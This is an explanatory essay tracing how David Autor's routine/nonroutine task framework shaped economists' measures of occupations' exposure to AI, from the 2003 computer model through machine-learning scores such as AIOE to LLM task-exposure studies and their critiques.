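# How David Autor's task framework shaped the measurement of jobs' exposure to AI

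## 2003 to 2013: sorting work into routine and nonroutine tasks

Economists who want to know which jobs artificial intelligence (AI) will affect usually start from tasks rather than whole jobs. *The "task approach" to labor markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Reconciling a bank statement is one example. An occupation such as bookkeeper is a bundle of tasks. If researchers can judge which tasks a technology can do, they can add up those judgements to score each occupation. For AI, this score is usually called exposure. It measures how far AI could affect an occupation's work, but not whether the people in that occupation will gain or lose.

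David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the approach with Frank Levy, also of MIT, and Richard Murnane of Harvard. Their 2003 paper was about computers and barely covered AI, but the research group Epoch AI concludes in a review of methods for predicting automation that attempts to measure it task by task "arguably began" with that paper. Later researchers kept the paper's idea of a job as a bundle of tasks, though most dropped its theory of which tasks machines can do.

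### What a computer can do

In the last decades of the twentieth century, American industries that bought many computers also hired many graduates. The same pattern held within firms and across factories. Economists called it skill-biased technical change, meaning that new technology raises the demand for educated workers relative to other workers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) agreed with critics that this "merely labels the correlation without explaining its cause". The term didn't explain why a computer makes a graduate more useful and a filing clerk less so.

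"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" starts from the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. Modern computers are vastly faster, but the paper argues that they still carry out stored instructions that fix in advance what happens at each step, as the loom did. It therefore defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules.

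A task is routine if someone can write down the rules for doing it, whether or not people find it dull. Driving through city traffic bores plenty of commuters, but it was nonroutine in 2003 because nobody could write down its rules. Autor and his coauthors drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver's skill does not consist of a theory of the motorcar, and a driver who tried to dictate it to a programmer would leave most of it out. Reading a scrawled cheque was another of their examples.

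Crossing this distinction with an older one, between manual and cognitive work, gives four kinds of task and a prediction for each:

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers substitute for workers on a large scale. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others. Computers strongly complement workers. |
| **Manual** | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers substitute for workers on a large scale. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers have little effect either way. |

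A machine substitutes for workers when it does a task in their place, and complements them when it makes their other tasks more valuable, as a quick and thorough search of past cases makes a lawyer's argument worth more. A machine can substitute for workers without copying everything they do. Autor and colleagues give the example of the cash machine, which took over much of a bank teller's work even though it couldn't check a signature or chat.

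### The model

The formal version is a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is labour in routine tasks, L_N is labour in nonroutine tasks, and C is computer capital. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine tasks in production. L_R and C are added inside the bracket, so a unit of computer capital can replace a unit of routine labour. Because the bracket multiplies L_N, more routine input, whether from clerks or machines, makes an extra hour of nonroutine work more productive.

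The one thing that drives change in the model is the price of computing, ρ, which keeps falling. Since employers can always buy computing instead of routine labour, the routine wage w_R has to equal ρ. Employers go on adding computers until one more unit is worth no more than it costs. Write θ for the ratio of routine to nonroutine input, (L_R + C)/L_N. The value of that last unit is (1−β)θ^(−β), and setting it equal to ρ shows that θ rises by about 1/β percent for each one percent fall in ρ. The nonroutine wage relative to the routine wage, w_N/w_R, moves in step with θ, so

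Δ ln(w_N / w_R) = −(1/β) · Δ ln ρ

Suppose β is 0.5 and the price of computing falls by 10 log points, or about 9.5%. The nonroutine wage then rises by 20 log points, or about 22%, relative to the routine wage. This is because the routine wage falls by 10 log points along with the price of computing, while the nonroutine wage rises by 10.

Workers in the model can do either kind of task, but some are relatively better at routine tasks and others at nonroutine ones, and each chooses whichever pays more. As the pay gap between nonroutine and routine tasks widens, workers who were almost as well off doing either leave routine work. The economy still ends up using more routine input relative to nonroutine input, because computers more than replace the routine work those people did. Applying the model to graduates requires a further, reasonable assumption that they are relatively better at nonroutine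 tasks. The model's prediction that pay for routine work falls also matters, because what happened to wages in routine jobs later became a puzzle.

An economy has only one price of computing, which makes this hard to test. Autor and colleagues therefore gave each industry its own β. An industry with a low β relies heavily on routine tasks, so it should respond more strongly than others when computing gets cheaper. Industries that buy more computers should also shift more labour from routine tasks to nonroutine ones.

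### Finding tasks in the data

The United States had no data source designed to track routine and nonroutine work over several decades. What it had was the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), a Labor Department handbook for matching job seekers to vacancies. Examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 dimensions, from training time to temperament. The authors chose five of these to stand in for their task types:

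- direction, control and planning of activities, for nonroutine interactive tasks
- mathematical requirements, for nonroutine analytic tasks
- adaptability to work with set limits, tolerances or standards, for routine cognitive tasks
- finger dexterity, for routine manual tasks
- coordination of eye, hand and foot, for nonroutine manual tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane attached the ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) to census and survey data on which jobs people held. DOT ratings have no natural unit, so the researchers converted each one into a rank in the 1960 distribution. A score of 50 is the 1960 average, and a fall of five "centiles" means the average has dropped five places out of a hundred on the 1960 scale.

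These are loose proxies. None of the five ratings directly measures whether someone could write down the rules for a task, which is the distinction the theory depends on. Finger dexterity seems the weakest. The examples in the Labor Department's manual include attaching hands to watch faces and packing fruit, but nonroutine work such as dentistry also requires nimble fingers. When Autor, Levy and Murnane replaced the ratings with composites built from several DOT ratings each, most of the results kept their direction, but some weakened. The composite for routine cognitive work was significantly linked to computers only in the 1990s, and the one for interactive work was linked to them in the 1960s, before computers could have had much to do with it. They conceded that the choice of variables matters.

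### What they found

The first check was whether industries with more routine work in 1960 later made more use of computers. Across 140 industries, each extra percentage point in the 1960 share of routine tasks was associated with a position 1.85 percentiles higher in the 1997 ranking by computer use (standard error 0.48). Two industries ten points apart in 1960 would therefore be about 19 percentiles apart in 1997, or some 13 percentage points apart in the share of their workers using a computer. The relationship is clear but not tight, since the routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation between industries. The 1960 figures also combine employment counts from that year with 1977 ratings of what each occupation involved.

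Over the following decades, work shifted as the theory implies. Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive input fell by 8.7 centiles and routine manual input by 4.3, while nonroutine analytic input rose by 6.8 and nonroutine interactive input by 11.5. Both routine measures had been rising in the 1960s. Average routine cognitive input fell far more among women, from 58.2 to 41.6, than among men, from 50.8 to 46.6. Nonroutine manual work shrank throughout, which the theory neither predicts nor rules out.

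The evidence that computers were responsible comes from differences between industries. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, the industries that computerised fastest generally moved furthest from routine to nonroutine work. The same regressions, with the main measures, show no significant relationship for the 1960s. Hiring more graduates does not fully explain the pattern, because the computerising industries also cut routine work and added interactive work among workers whose education ended with high school.

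The tasks within occupations changed too. In 1976 the Labor Department's careers handbook said secretaries typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 its entry included training new staff, doing research on the internet and handling duties that had once belonged to managers. To see whether this was typical, Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the DOT. Occupations where computer use grew more had lost more of their routine cognitive content. They found no such relationship for routine manual content.

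The direction of computers' effect on demand for graduates is much better established than its size. In the published abstract, Autor and colleagues attribute 60% of the estimated shift in demand toward graduates between 1970 and 1998 to changes in tasks, with almost half of that coming from changes inside occupations. The paper's calculations support a more limited claim. For 1970 to 1998, they could count only movements of workers between occupations, and the part they attribute to computers explains 20 to 25% of the shift. The estimates of 60 to 90% cover 1980 to 1998, when they could add changes inside occupations, which make up almost 40% of the computer effect. An earlier version, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2001), put the total at 30 to 40%. They call the exercise illustrative, partly because it treats computers as the cause of task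 change when firms presumably decide on both together.

### From a theory to a score

By then the Labor Department had replaced the DOT with O*NET, a database that describes roughly 900 to 1,000 occupations by their tasks, abilities and skills. Autor and colleagues had chosen not to use O*NET because it could not show change over time, but it was the obvious source for an up-to-date picture of occupations. In 2011 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Autor used it to rebuild the task categories. Their routine cognitive score, for instance, combines ratings of how much a job involves repeating the same tasks, how much it demands exactness, and how structured it is. Other researchers could now use these scores instead of building their own. The ratings differed slightly from the original idea, though, because repeating tasks is not quite the same as following rules that a programmer can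 write down.

Acemoglu and Autor also changed the theory. In their model, which Autor summarises, production uses a range of tasks ordered by complexity. Low-skilled workers do the simplest tasks, high-skilled workers the most complex, and medium-skilled workers those in between. Computers take over tasks in the middle of the range, which include much clerical and production work. The displaced workers have to move to tasks they are less good at, and their wages can fall even as total output rises. The model fitted the growth of employment in both the best-paid and the worst-paid occupations, a pattern that the two-task model of 2003 could not easily produce.

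In 2013 Autor and David Dorn, another labour economist, boiled the DOT measures down to a single number per occupation, routine task intensity (RTI):

RTI = ln(T_R) − ln(T_M) − ln(T_A)

The three terms are the occupation's routine, manual and abstract task scores in 1980, where "abstract" covers the analytic and interactive tasks of the 2003 paper. RTI measures how routine a job is relative to the rest of its content. A hypothetical clerical job that scores 8 on routine tasks, 1 on manual and 2 on abstract would have an RTI of ln 4, or about 1.4. A managerial job that scores 2 on routine tasks, 1 on manual and 8 on abstract would have an RTI of about −1.4.

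A single number per occupation is convenient because anyone with employment data can attach it and see which regions or industries have the most routine work. But it assumes that an occupation's tasks stay the same. A secretary in 2000 gets the same score as a secretary in 1980, although the 2003 paper had found that much of the effect of computers was to change the tasks within occupations. Any score that describes an occupation at one moment has this problem, whatever the technology.

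A high score also doesn't mean that the work will be automated, because a task that a machine can do still goes to a person wherever the person costs less. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used robots heavily in its Japanese car plants but sparingly in India, where much the same technology was available but labour was far cheaper. In the same essay, he complained that definitions of tasks were loose and inconsistent, and warned colleagues against confident predictions about the future of work.

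The nonroutine category posed a larger difficulty, because a neural network learns from examples and can therefore take on a task whose rules nobody has managed to write down. In 2003 Autor and colleagues had been careful to write that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present". In a footnote they wrote that pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, was still under development and had played little part in the computer revolution so far. Speech recognition of that kind, they noted, could pick out words and short phrases but could handle only rudimentary conversation.

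## 2013 to 2022: the first exposure scores for machine learning

Machine learning removed the reason for the routine test. The economist Webb (2019) explains in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* that the programmer writes a procedure for learning, and the system works out how to do the task from examples or by trial and error. People can't say how they recognise a face, but they can label thousands of photographs, and a system can learn to recognise faces from them.

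Driving became a counterexample to the old test. In 2004, Levy and Murnane still considered it out of reach for computers, but six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne (2013) recount this episode in *The Future of Employment* and conclude that the 2003 task model "will not hold" for the twenty-first century.

If written rules no longer mark the limit of what machines can do, researchers need another test. Webb suggests that a learning system needs plenty of data, a way to measure success and some means of acting on the world. Sorting farm produce meets these conditions, but advising a student on research doesn't, because few people record such conversations and nobody can score them straight away. These conditions are sensible but much harder to apply to hundreds of occupations than a yes-or-no question about rules.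 Researchers therefore kept treating a job as a bundle of tasks and tried several ways of judging how exposed those tasks were to machine learning.

### Expert labels: 47% or 9%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford even kept the production function from Autor's 2003 paper. They relabelled its two kinds of labour "susceptible" and "non-susceptible", and defined non-susceptible labour by three obstacles engineers had yet to overcome: perceiving and handling objects in messy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They argued that machines could already do almost anything else, given enough data.

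To score occupations, Frey and Osborne first read the O*NET descriptions of 70 of them with a group of machine-learning researchers. The group gave an occupation a 1 if they thought current equipment could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from nine O*NET ratings, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010. Frey and Osborne thought machines could take over these jobs in "perhaps a decade or two", but did not estimate how many jobs machines actually would take over.

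When Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the rest, it reproduced the experts' judgements well, scoring about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But this shows only that the experts were consistent, and they could still have been wrong. The choice of ratings is also debatable. Frey and Osborne treated finger dexterity as an obstacle to automation, although Autor, Levy and Murnane had used it as a sign of routine manual work. In Frey and Osborne's results, the high-risk occupations needed slightly more finger dexterity on average than the low-risk ones (40 against 36 on a 100-point scale).

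The best-known objection to Frey and Osborne's scores came from *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), which pointed out that they rated whole occupations even though people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the figures were 92% and 4%.

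Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities varied with American workers' tasks, education, pay and other characteristics, then predicted a probability for each worker. Only 9% of US workers had a predicted probability of 70% or higher. Across 21 countries, this share also averaged 9%, and it ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

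Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so their lower number is not an independent estimate of what technology can do. Some of the fall may also be a statistical artefact, because predictions from a regression usually bunch toward the middle, so fewer of them will exceed 70% even if no job has become safer. The exercise does show that a count of "jobs at risk" is very sensitive to how one handles differences within occupations, a problem that the economists who built routine scores had already met.

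### Judging the tasks themselves

Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock stayed closer to the task framework. In 2018 they published scores based on a rubric, a list of questions about whether a task has the features that suit machine learning. Crowd workers answered the questions for the work activities in O*NET, and an occupation's "suitability for machine learning" is the average of their answers. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few consisted entirely of them. The rubric replaces the single question about rules with many questions about machine learning, and the crowd workers who answered them may have known little about the job or the technology.

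Webb used software instead of human judges to match AI patents to job tasks. The software extracted pairs of verbs and objects, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of 16,485 AI patents. It also extracted pairs from the task descriptions in O*NET, where a doctor's tasks include "Interpret tests to diagnose patient's condition". Each pair in a job description gets a score equal to the share of patent pairs that resemble it. If pairs like "diagnose condition" make up 0.1% of the patent pairs, the score is 0.001. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its pairs, with more weight for more important tasks.

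Webb then compared these scores with Autor's task categories. Exposure to AI rose steeply with an occupation's nonroutine analytic content, while exposure to software did not. To check his method, he confirmed that the software scores reproduced the main qualitative results of the 2003 paper. His AI scores for lawyers also agreed closely with a task-by-task assessment by Levy and Dana Remus.

Webb's AI scores were highest around the 90th percentile of wages. Frey and Osborne had found nearly the opposite, with the probability of automation falling as pay and education rose. This is partly because they considered robots and learning software together and treated creativity as an obstacle to automation, whereas Webb scored robots separately and used patents to identify which tasks were exposed. Patents are biased too, because they record what inventors are working on rather than what employers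 will buy, and they miss changes that make a task unnecessary. Webb's example is the railway ticket inspector, who loses work to a ticket barrier rather than to a robot that checks tickets on the train.

In 2019 Webb warned against reading the scores as predictions of job losses. His later abstract, *The impact of artificial intelligence on the labour market*, reports that employment and wages declined in occupations highly exposed to software and industrial robots. To expect the same pattern with AI, one must assume that AI will replace workers as those older technologies did.

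### AI Occupational Exposure: scoring abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, a computer scientist and two business-school researchers, built the score that other economists adopted most readily. It starts from the abilities workers draw on, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, rather than the tasks they do. O*NET also rates every occupation on 52 of these abilities.

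The first version measured past progress in AI. For a draft titled *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017) used records from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to calculate how fast error rates had fallen in fields such as image recognition. Computer science PhD students helped them link each field to the abilities. The published version, *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018), estimates which occupations' descriptions AI had changed most between 2010 and 2015, and compares these estimates with the government's planned updates to the descriptions. In the draft, the correlation between the two was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.07.

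The mature version is AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) set out in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. It covers ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, language modelling and strategy games. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated how closely each application relates to each ability, which gives a number x between 0 and 1. Adding up the ten numbers gives the exposure of ability j:

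A_j = x_1j + x_2j + … + x_10,j

The score for occupation k is a weighted average of these ability exposures:

AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j · L_jk · I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk · I_jk)

L is the level of the ability that the occupation requires, and I is the ability's importance to the occupation. Felten and colleagues divide each by the maximum of its O*NET scale so that both count equally.

Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 2. For a copy editor, written comprehension has a level of 0.8 and an importance of 0.9, which multiply to a weight of 0.72. Steadiness has a level of 0.2 and an importance of 0.4, for a weight of 0.08. The editor's score is (6 × 0.72 + 2 × 0.08) / 0.80, or 5.6. A roofer with weights of 0.12 for comprehension and 0.48 for steadiness scores (6 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.48) / 0.60, or 2.8. In the real data, a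 last step rescales the scores so that the average occupation gets zero. A negative score means only that a job's exposure is below average.

Dividing by the sum of the weights greatly changes some occupations' ranks. Surgeons need a wide range of abilities, so they would rank third for exposure without the division, but with it they rank 387th of 774 occupations. Physicists, who depend on a narrower and mostly cognitive set of abilities, fall only from fourth to 61st. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries rank highest, and dancers rank lowest.

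The AIOE formula uses only the ratings of relatedness and gives all ten applications the same weight. It does not include how well AI performs or, unlike the 2018 method, how fast it is improving. A breakthrough in translation would therefore not change any score until someone altered the weights or repeated the survey. Felten and colleagues did find that employers asked for AI skills more often when advertising jobs in high-scoring occupations, which suggests that the scores partly reflect where employers use AI.

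After the release of ChatGPT, Felten, Raj and Seamans adapted their scores to language models in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023). They multiplied each x by a weight α, which they set to 1 for language modelling and 0 for the other nine applications. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. This suggests that the method can barely distinguish a language model from an average of ten technologies that includes chess programs and music recognition, largely because AIOE tracks cognitive work whichever application one chooses. The top of the ranking changed more. Only four occupations appear in both top-20 lists, and the new list consists mostly of university teachers, with telemarketers in first place.

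The score does not show whether AI will help workers or replace them. Felten and colleagues note that a language model could give a human telemarketer useful prompts, or a bot could make the call instead. They chose the word "exposure" to stay neutral between these outcomes. The 2003 theory, by contrast, predicted an outcome for each type of task.

### How much AIOE owes to Autor

AIOE is based on the abilities an occupation needs, not on its tasks. Two occupations that need the same abilities to the same degree get the same score, even if workers in one draft contracts and workers in the other interview witnesses. Later users still often describe AIOE as a count of tasks. For example, in *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) explain that workers are more exposed when AI can perform more of their occupation's tasks, and then rank occupations by AIOE.

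Felten, Raj and Seamans encouraged the confusion at first. Their 2017 draft calls the method a "task-based approach" and cites a paper by Autor and Michael Handel for the idea of labour as a bundle, though the draft describes a bundle of skills. The 2021 article cites Autor and Handel for the same idea, but describes a bundle of "skills and abilities". It cites the 2003 paper only when interpreting the results, as evidence that computers had also affected cognitive work. The 2023 paper doesn't cite the 2003 paper, and mentions a 2015 essay by Autor only in a list of studies of automation. So the practice of breaking an occupation into parts and adding up the scores came to AIOE from Autor's work, but the choice of parts and the method of scoring them did not.

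The citation of Autor and Handel is also a little awkward because AIOE gives every worker in an occupation the same score, while their paper contains evidence that tasks differ a great deal between workers in one occupation. Arntz and colleagues rely on the paper for that evidence.

### Autor puts the scores to work

Autor used the new scores to study hiring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues had no direct record of which employers had adopted AI, so they inferred adoption from job advertisements, because employers that start to use machine learning usually advertise for people who understand it. Their data covered nearly all US online vacancies for 2007 and for 2010 to 2018. They gave each establishment, such as a bank branch or a factory, an exposure score based on the occupations it was hiring for in 2010 to 2012, and followed its later vacancies.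 They left out the information technology and professional services sectors, which sell AI rather than merely use it.

Their model defines exposure as the share of an establishment's tasks that AI has become able to do. In the simplest case, where AI can fully replace a worker within a task, employment outside AI roles changes by

Δ ln ℓ = [−1 + (ε · r − 1) · π] × exposure

The −1 is the direct loss of tasks to machines. The rest is the extra work that comes from lower costs. Here π is the average saving on the automated tasks, r is how much of a cost reduction is passed on in the customer's price, and ε is how strongly demand responds to that price. If AI saves 30% on those tasks, the whole saving is passed on to customers, and ε is 3, then the bracket equals −0.4, and an establishment with 10% exposure cuts this employment by about 4%. With the same saving fully passed on, employment would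 grow only if ε were above about 4.3. The model therefore allows employment to rise or fall, and researchers need data to find out which happens.

Acemoglu and colleagues used three proxies for that share of tasks: the earlier Felten, Raj and Seamans measure, Webb's patent score and the suitability index. Establishments that scored one standard deviation higher on the Felten measure, roughly the gap between finance and mining, later posted 15% more AI vacancies. Exposed establishments also dropped some old skill requirements and added new ones. They hired fewer people, both outside AI roles and overall, with the sharpest declines between 2014 and 2018, when AI recruitment was surging.

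The fall in hiring appears in every specification with the Felten measure and in most with Webb's, but not with the suitability index. Acemoglu and colleagues put more weight on the first two because they more reliably predicted which establishments would recruit AI specialists. That is a reasonable basis for choosing, but the finding still depends on which score is used. Tania Babina and coauthors, studying the same period, found that firms investing in AI grew faster than others. They measured actual adoption rather than suitability for AI, which may explain the difference. Acemoglu and colleagues detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations and industries, and concluded that AI was still too small relative to the US labour market for an effect to show up at that level.

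A single exposure score can't separate jobs that a technology replaces from jobs that it makes more valuable, so Autor also tried measuring the two separately. In *New Frontiers* (2022), he, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared the text of US patents with two descriptions of each occupation. Similarity to the tasks workers perform counts as exposure to automation. Similarity to what the occupation produces, taken from detailed job titles in census indexes, counts as exposure to augmentation, meaning technology that extends what workers can make or offer. An occupation can score high on both. After 1940, new job titles appeared mainly in occupations with high exposure to augmentation. Demand for labour also grew in those occupations, while exposure to automation reduced demand. The patents cover all kinds of technology, so the results describe eighty years of innovation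 in general, with machine learning only a small part at the end.

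## 2023 to 2026: scoring tasks for large language models

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on text and can write, code and answer questions. AIOE, which scores broad abilities, could barely distinguish them from other kinds of AI. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) went back to scoring tasks one by one. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, had helped write the rubric for suitability for machine learning. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the type of model OpenAI builds, are general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine.

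### Could a language model halve the time?

Autor's routine test asked whether anyone could write down the rules for a task. Eloundou and colleagues asked only about the result: could an LLM at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality? They applied this test to the 19,265 tasks that O*NET listed for 1,016 occupations, and sorted the tasks into three classes:

- **E0, no exposure:** an LLM would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
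- **E1, direct exposure:** an LLM with a simple chat interface could halve the time.
- **E2, exposure with extra software:** a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of an LLM could.

The 50% threshold is, as they admit, somewhat arbitrary. E2 also requires raters to imagine software that nobody may have built yet, so each occupation gets three scores, which differ in how much weight they give to E2. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta adds half of the E2 tasks, and zeta adds all of them. Take an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0:

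α = 2/10 = 0.2

β = (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.4

ζ = (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6

The best-known results use beta. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Because beta counts an E2 task as half a task, an occupation can reach 50% with every task in E2 and none in E1. Based on the human ratings, only 3% of workers were in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed under alpha, compared with 49% under zeta. The abstract of the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, gives the two extremes instead, 1.8% of jobs with simple interfaces alone and just over 46% with current and likely future software.

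Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed. In the human ratings, occupations that need almost no preparation, such as dishwashing, had an average beta of 0.06. Those that usually need a bachelor's degree averaged 0.47, and those that need a master's degree or more averaged 0.43. The raters were judging what the models of early 2023 could do, with or without extra software.

### How far the raters agreed

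The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew the technology better than the jobs, and they mostly rated general work activities without seeing which occupation each belonged to. One activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers the work of both an online merchant and a casino cashier who hands money across a counter.

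GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated every task together with its occupation, using a prompt the researchers had adjusted to bring its answers closer to human ones. It agreed with the human raters 80.8% of the time on the alpha measure, 65.6% on beta and 82.1% on zeta. People put about 15% of tasks in E1 and GPT-4 about 14%, so random labeling at those rates would already produce about 75% agreement on alpha. The correlation between the alpha ratings was only 0.22, against 0.65 for zeta. People and GPT-4 broadly agreed on which tasks an LLM could speed up with other software, but not on which ones a chatbot could speed up by itself.

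A slightly different prompt also changed GPT-4's label for about a quarter of tasks. Averages over hundreds of occupations can be reliable despite this much noise, but the rank of a single occupation is less reliable. On the beta measure, GPT-4 ranked mathematicians first, at 100%, while the human raters ranked survey researchers first, at 84%.

### What remains of the routine test

Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with earlier ones, including the routine scores Acemoglu and Autor built in 2011. With pay and the other scores held fixed, an occupation with one standard deviation more routine cognitive content had a beta about 0.07 higher in GPT-4's ratings and 0.04 higher in the human ratings. An occupation with one standard deviation more routine manual content had a beta 0.11 lower in both sets of ratings.

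The 2003 prediction therefore holds for LLMs on routine cognitive tasks but not on routine manual ones, because an LLM produces text and can't repeat a physical movement as a computer-controlled machine can. The comparison omits Acemoglu and Autor's nonroutine scores, so it can't show whether LLMs can also do the work that Autor, Levy and Murnane thought computers couldn't do.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, had an LLM sort O*NET tasks into Autor's categories, using a prompt adapted from one by Autor and Neil Thompson, and then looked at each task's 2023 exposure class. Tasks rated E1, meaning exposed to a chatbot alone, made up 15% of the work in their sample. About two-thirds of that was routine cognitive work, the kind of office work that computers had already been taking over. Tasks rated E2, meaning exposed only with extra software, made up 42%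 and were mainly nonroutine cognitive work, including work with other people.

The two-thirds figure is probably too high, because Bouquet and Sheffi weight tasks by how often workers do them, and nonroutine tasks tend to take longer each time. Their labels for routine cognitive work also match an established measure only loosely, with an R² of 0.25.

Eloundou and colleagues write that their method "primarily builds upon" the suitability rubric, which makes Autor's influence on the scoring indirect. They take from the task framework the assumption that a job is the sum of its tasks, and they warn that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work. A list of tasks may leave out tacit skills that a competent worker needs, and some tasks can't start until others are finished. Polanyi's point about knowledge that people can't put into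 words, which described a limit on programmers in 2003, here applies to whoever writes the list of tasks.

### Exposure to AI or cognitive work?

Economists often use exposure scores to look for the effects of AI on pay and jobs. This works only if the scores pick out something about AI rather than something about office work in general. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested three of them on 773 occupations, using indices of cognitive and manual ability and Autor and Dorn's routine task intensity (RTI):

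| Correlation with | AIOE | GPT-4 score from 2023 | Webb's AI patent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability index | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Manual ability index | −0.91 | −0.83 | not given |
| Routine task intensity | −0.33 | −0.30 | not given |
| AIOE | 1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Rai concludes that AIOE and the GPT-4 score are largely new labels for cognitive work. Both scores rise with pay, but the relationship reverses once Rai controls for cognitive content. Controlling for RTI makes little difference. The negative correlation with RTI is compatible with the positive link with routine cognitive work that Eloundou and colleagues found, because RTI subtracts an occupation's abstract content. A job with plenty of routine paperwork and even more analysis therefore still gets a low RTI.

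LLMs work on text, so a good measure of exposure to them should be higher for editors than for roofers, and a strong correlation with cognitive work isn't in itself a fault. But the correlation causes a problem when a researcher uses the score to explain a change in pay or hiring, because anything else that affects office workers will look like an effect of AI. Rai's remedy is to control for cognitive content. Webb's score avoids the problem, but Rai points out that nobody has shown that it measures exposure to AI properly either.

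*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) contains a similar warning. Its new exposure score has a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with the 2023 beta, depending on which model rates the tasks. Among the tasks left after a first screen removes physical work, the correlation drops to between 0.38 and 0.43. Removing the easiest cases should lower the correlation somewhat, but this drop is large. The two scores mostly agree on which work is physical, but they agree much less on which desk work is most exposed.

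### Counting tasks or counting hours

To score an occupation from its task ratings, researchers have to decide how much each task counts. Eloundou and colleagues usually gave tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. They also tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings and found no significant change, though they noticed that barbers looked oddly exposed when importance was ignored. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure models, repeats that the 2023 results were not sensitive to weighting.

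That holds overall but not for individual occupations. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, weighted tasks by the share of the working day they take up. O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes. Someone who answers twelve five-minute calls a day and spends four hours on one report does the calling task twelve times as often as the report, but spends only a quarter as much time on it.

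To estimate how long tasks take, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked an LLM, for every pair of tasks in an occupation, which one takes longer to do once. They then solved for durations that fit these answers, O*NET's data on how often workers do each task, and a seven-hour day. Using a recent version of the 2023 rubric, they found that weighting tasks by time lowers exposure for most occupations but raises it for the most exposed. Massage therapists fall from 44% to 16% because their exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take up little of their day. Actuaries rise from 37% to 89% because they spend most of their day on a few exposed tasks, such as calculating premiums.

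Counting hours rather than tasks removes 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations from the list. Nine of the 11 are clerical or customer service jobs, including telemarketers and bookkeeping clerks, and the occupations that replace them include statisticians, economists and computer programmers. The durations are estimates. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks, their rankings agreed moderately with the estimated rankings (correlations of 0.50 to 0.66). For 64% of occupations, the researchers had to drop part of the LLM's ranking to find any solution. The case for counting hours seems strong, but a figure like 89% for actuaries needs checking against real working days.

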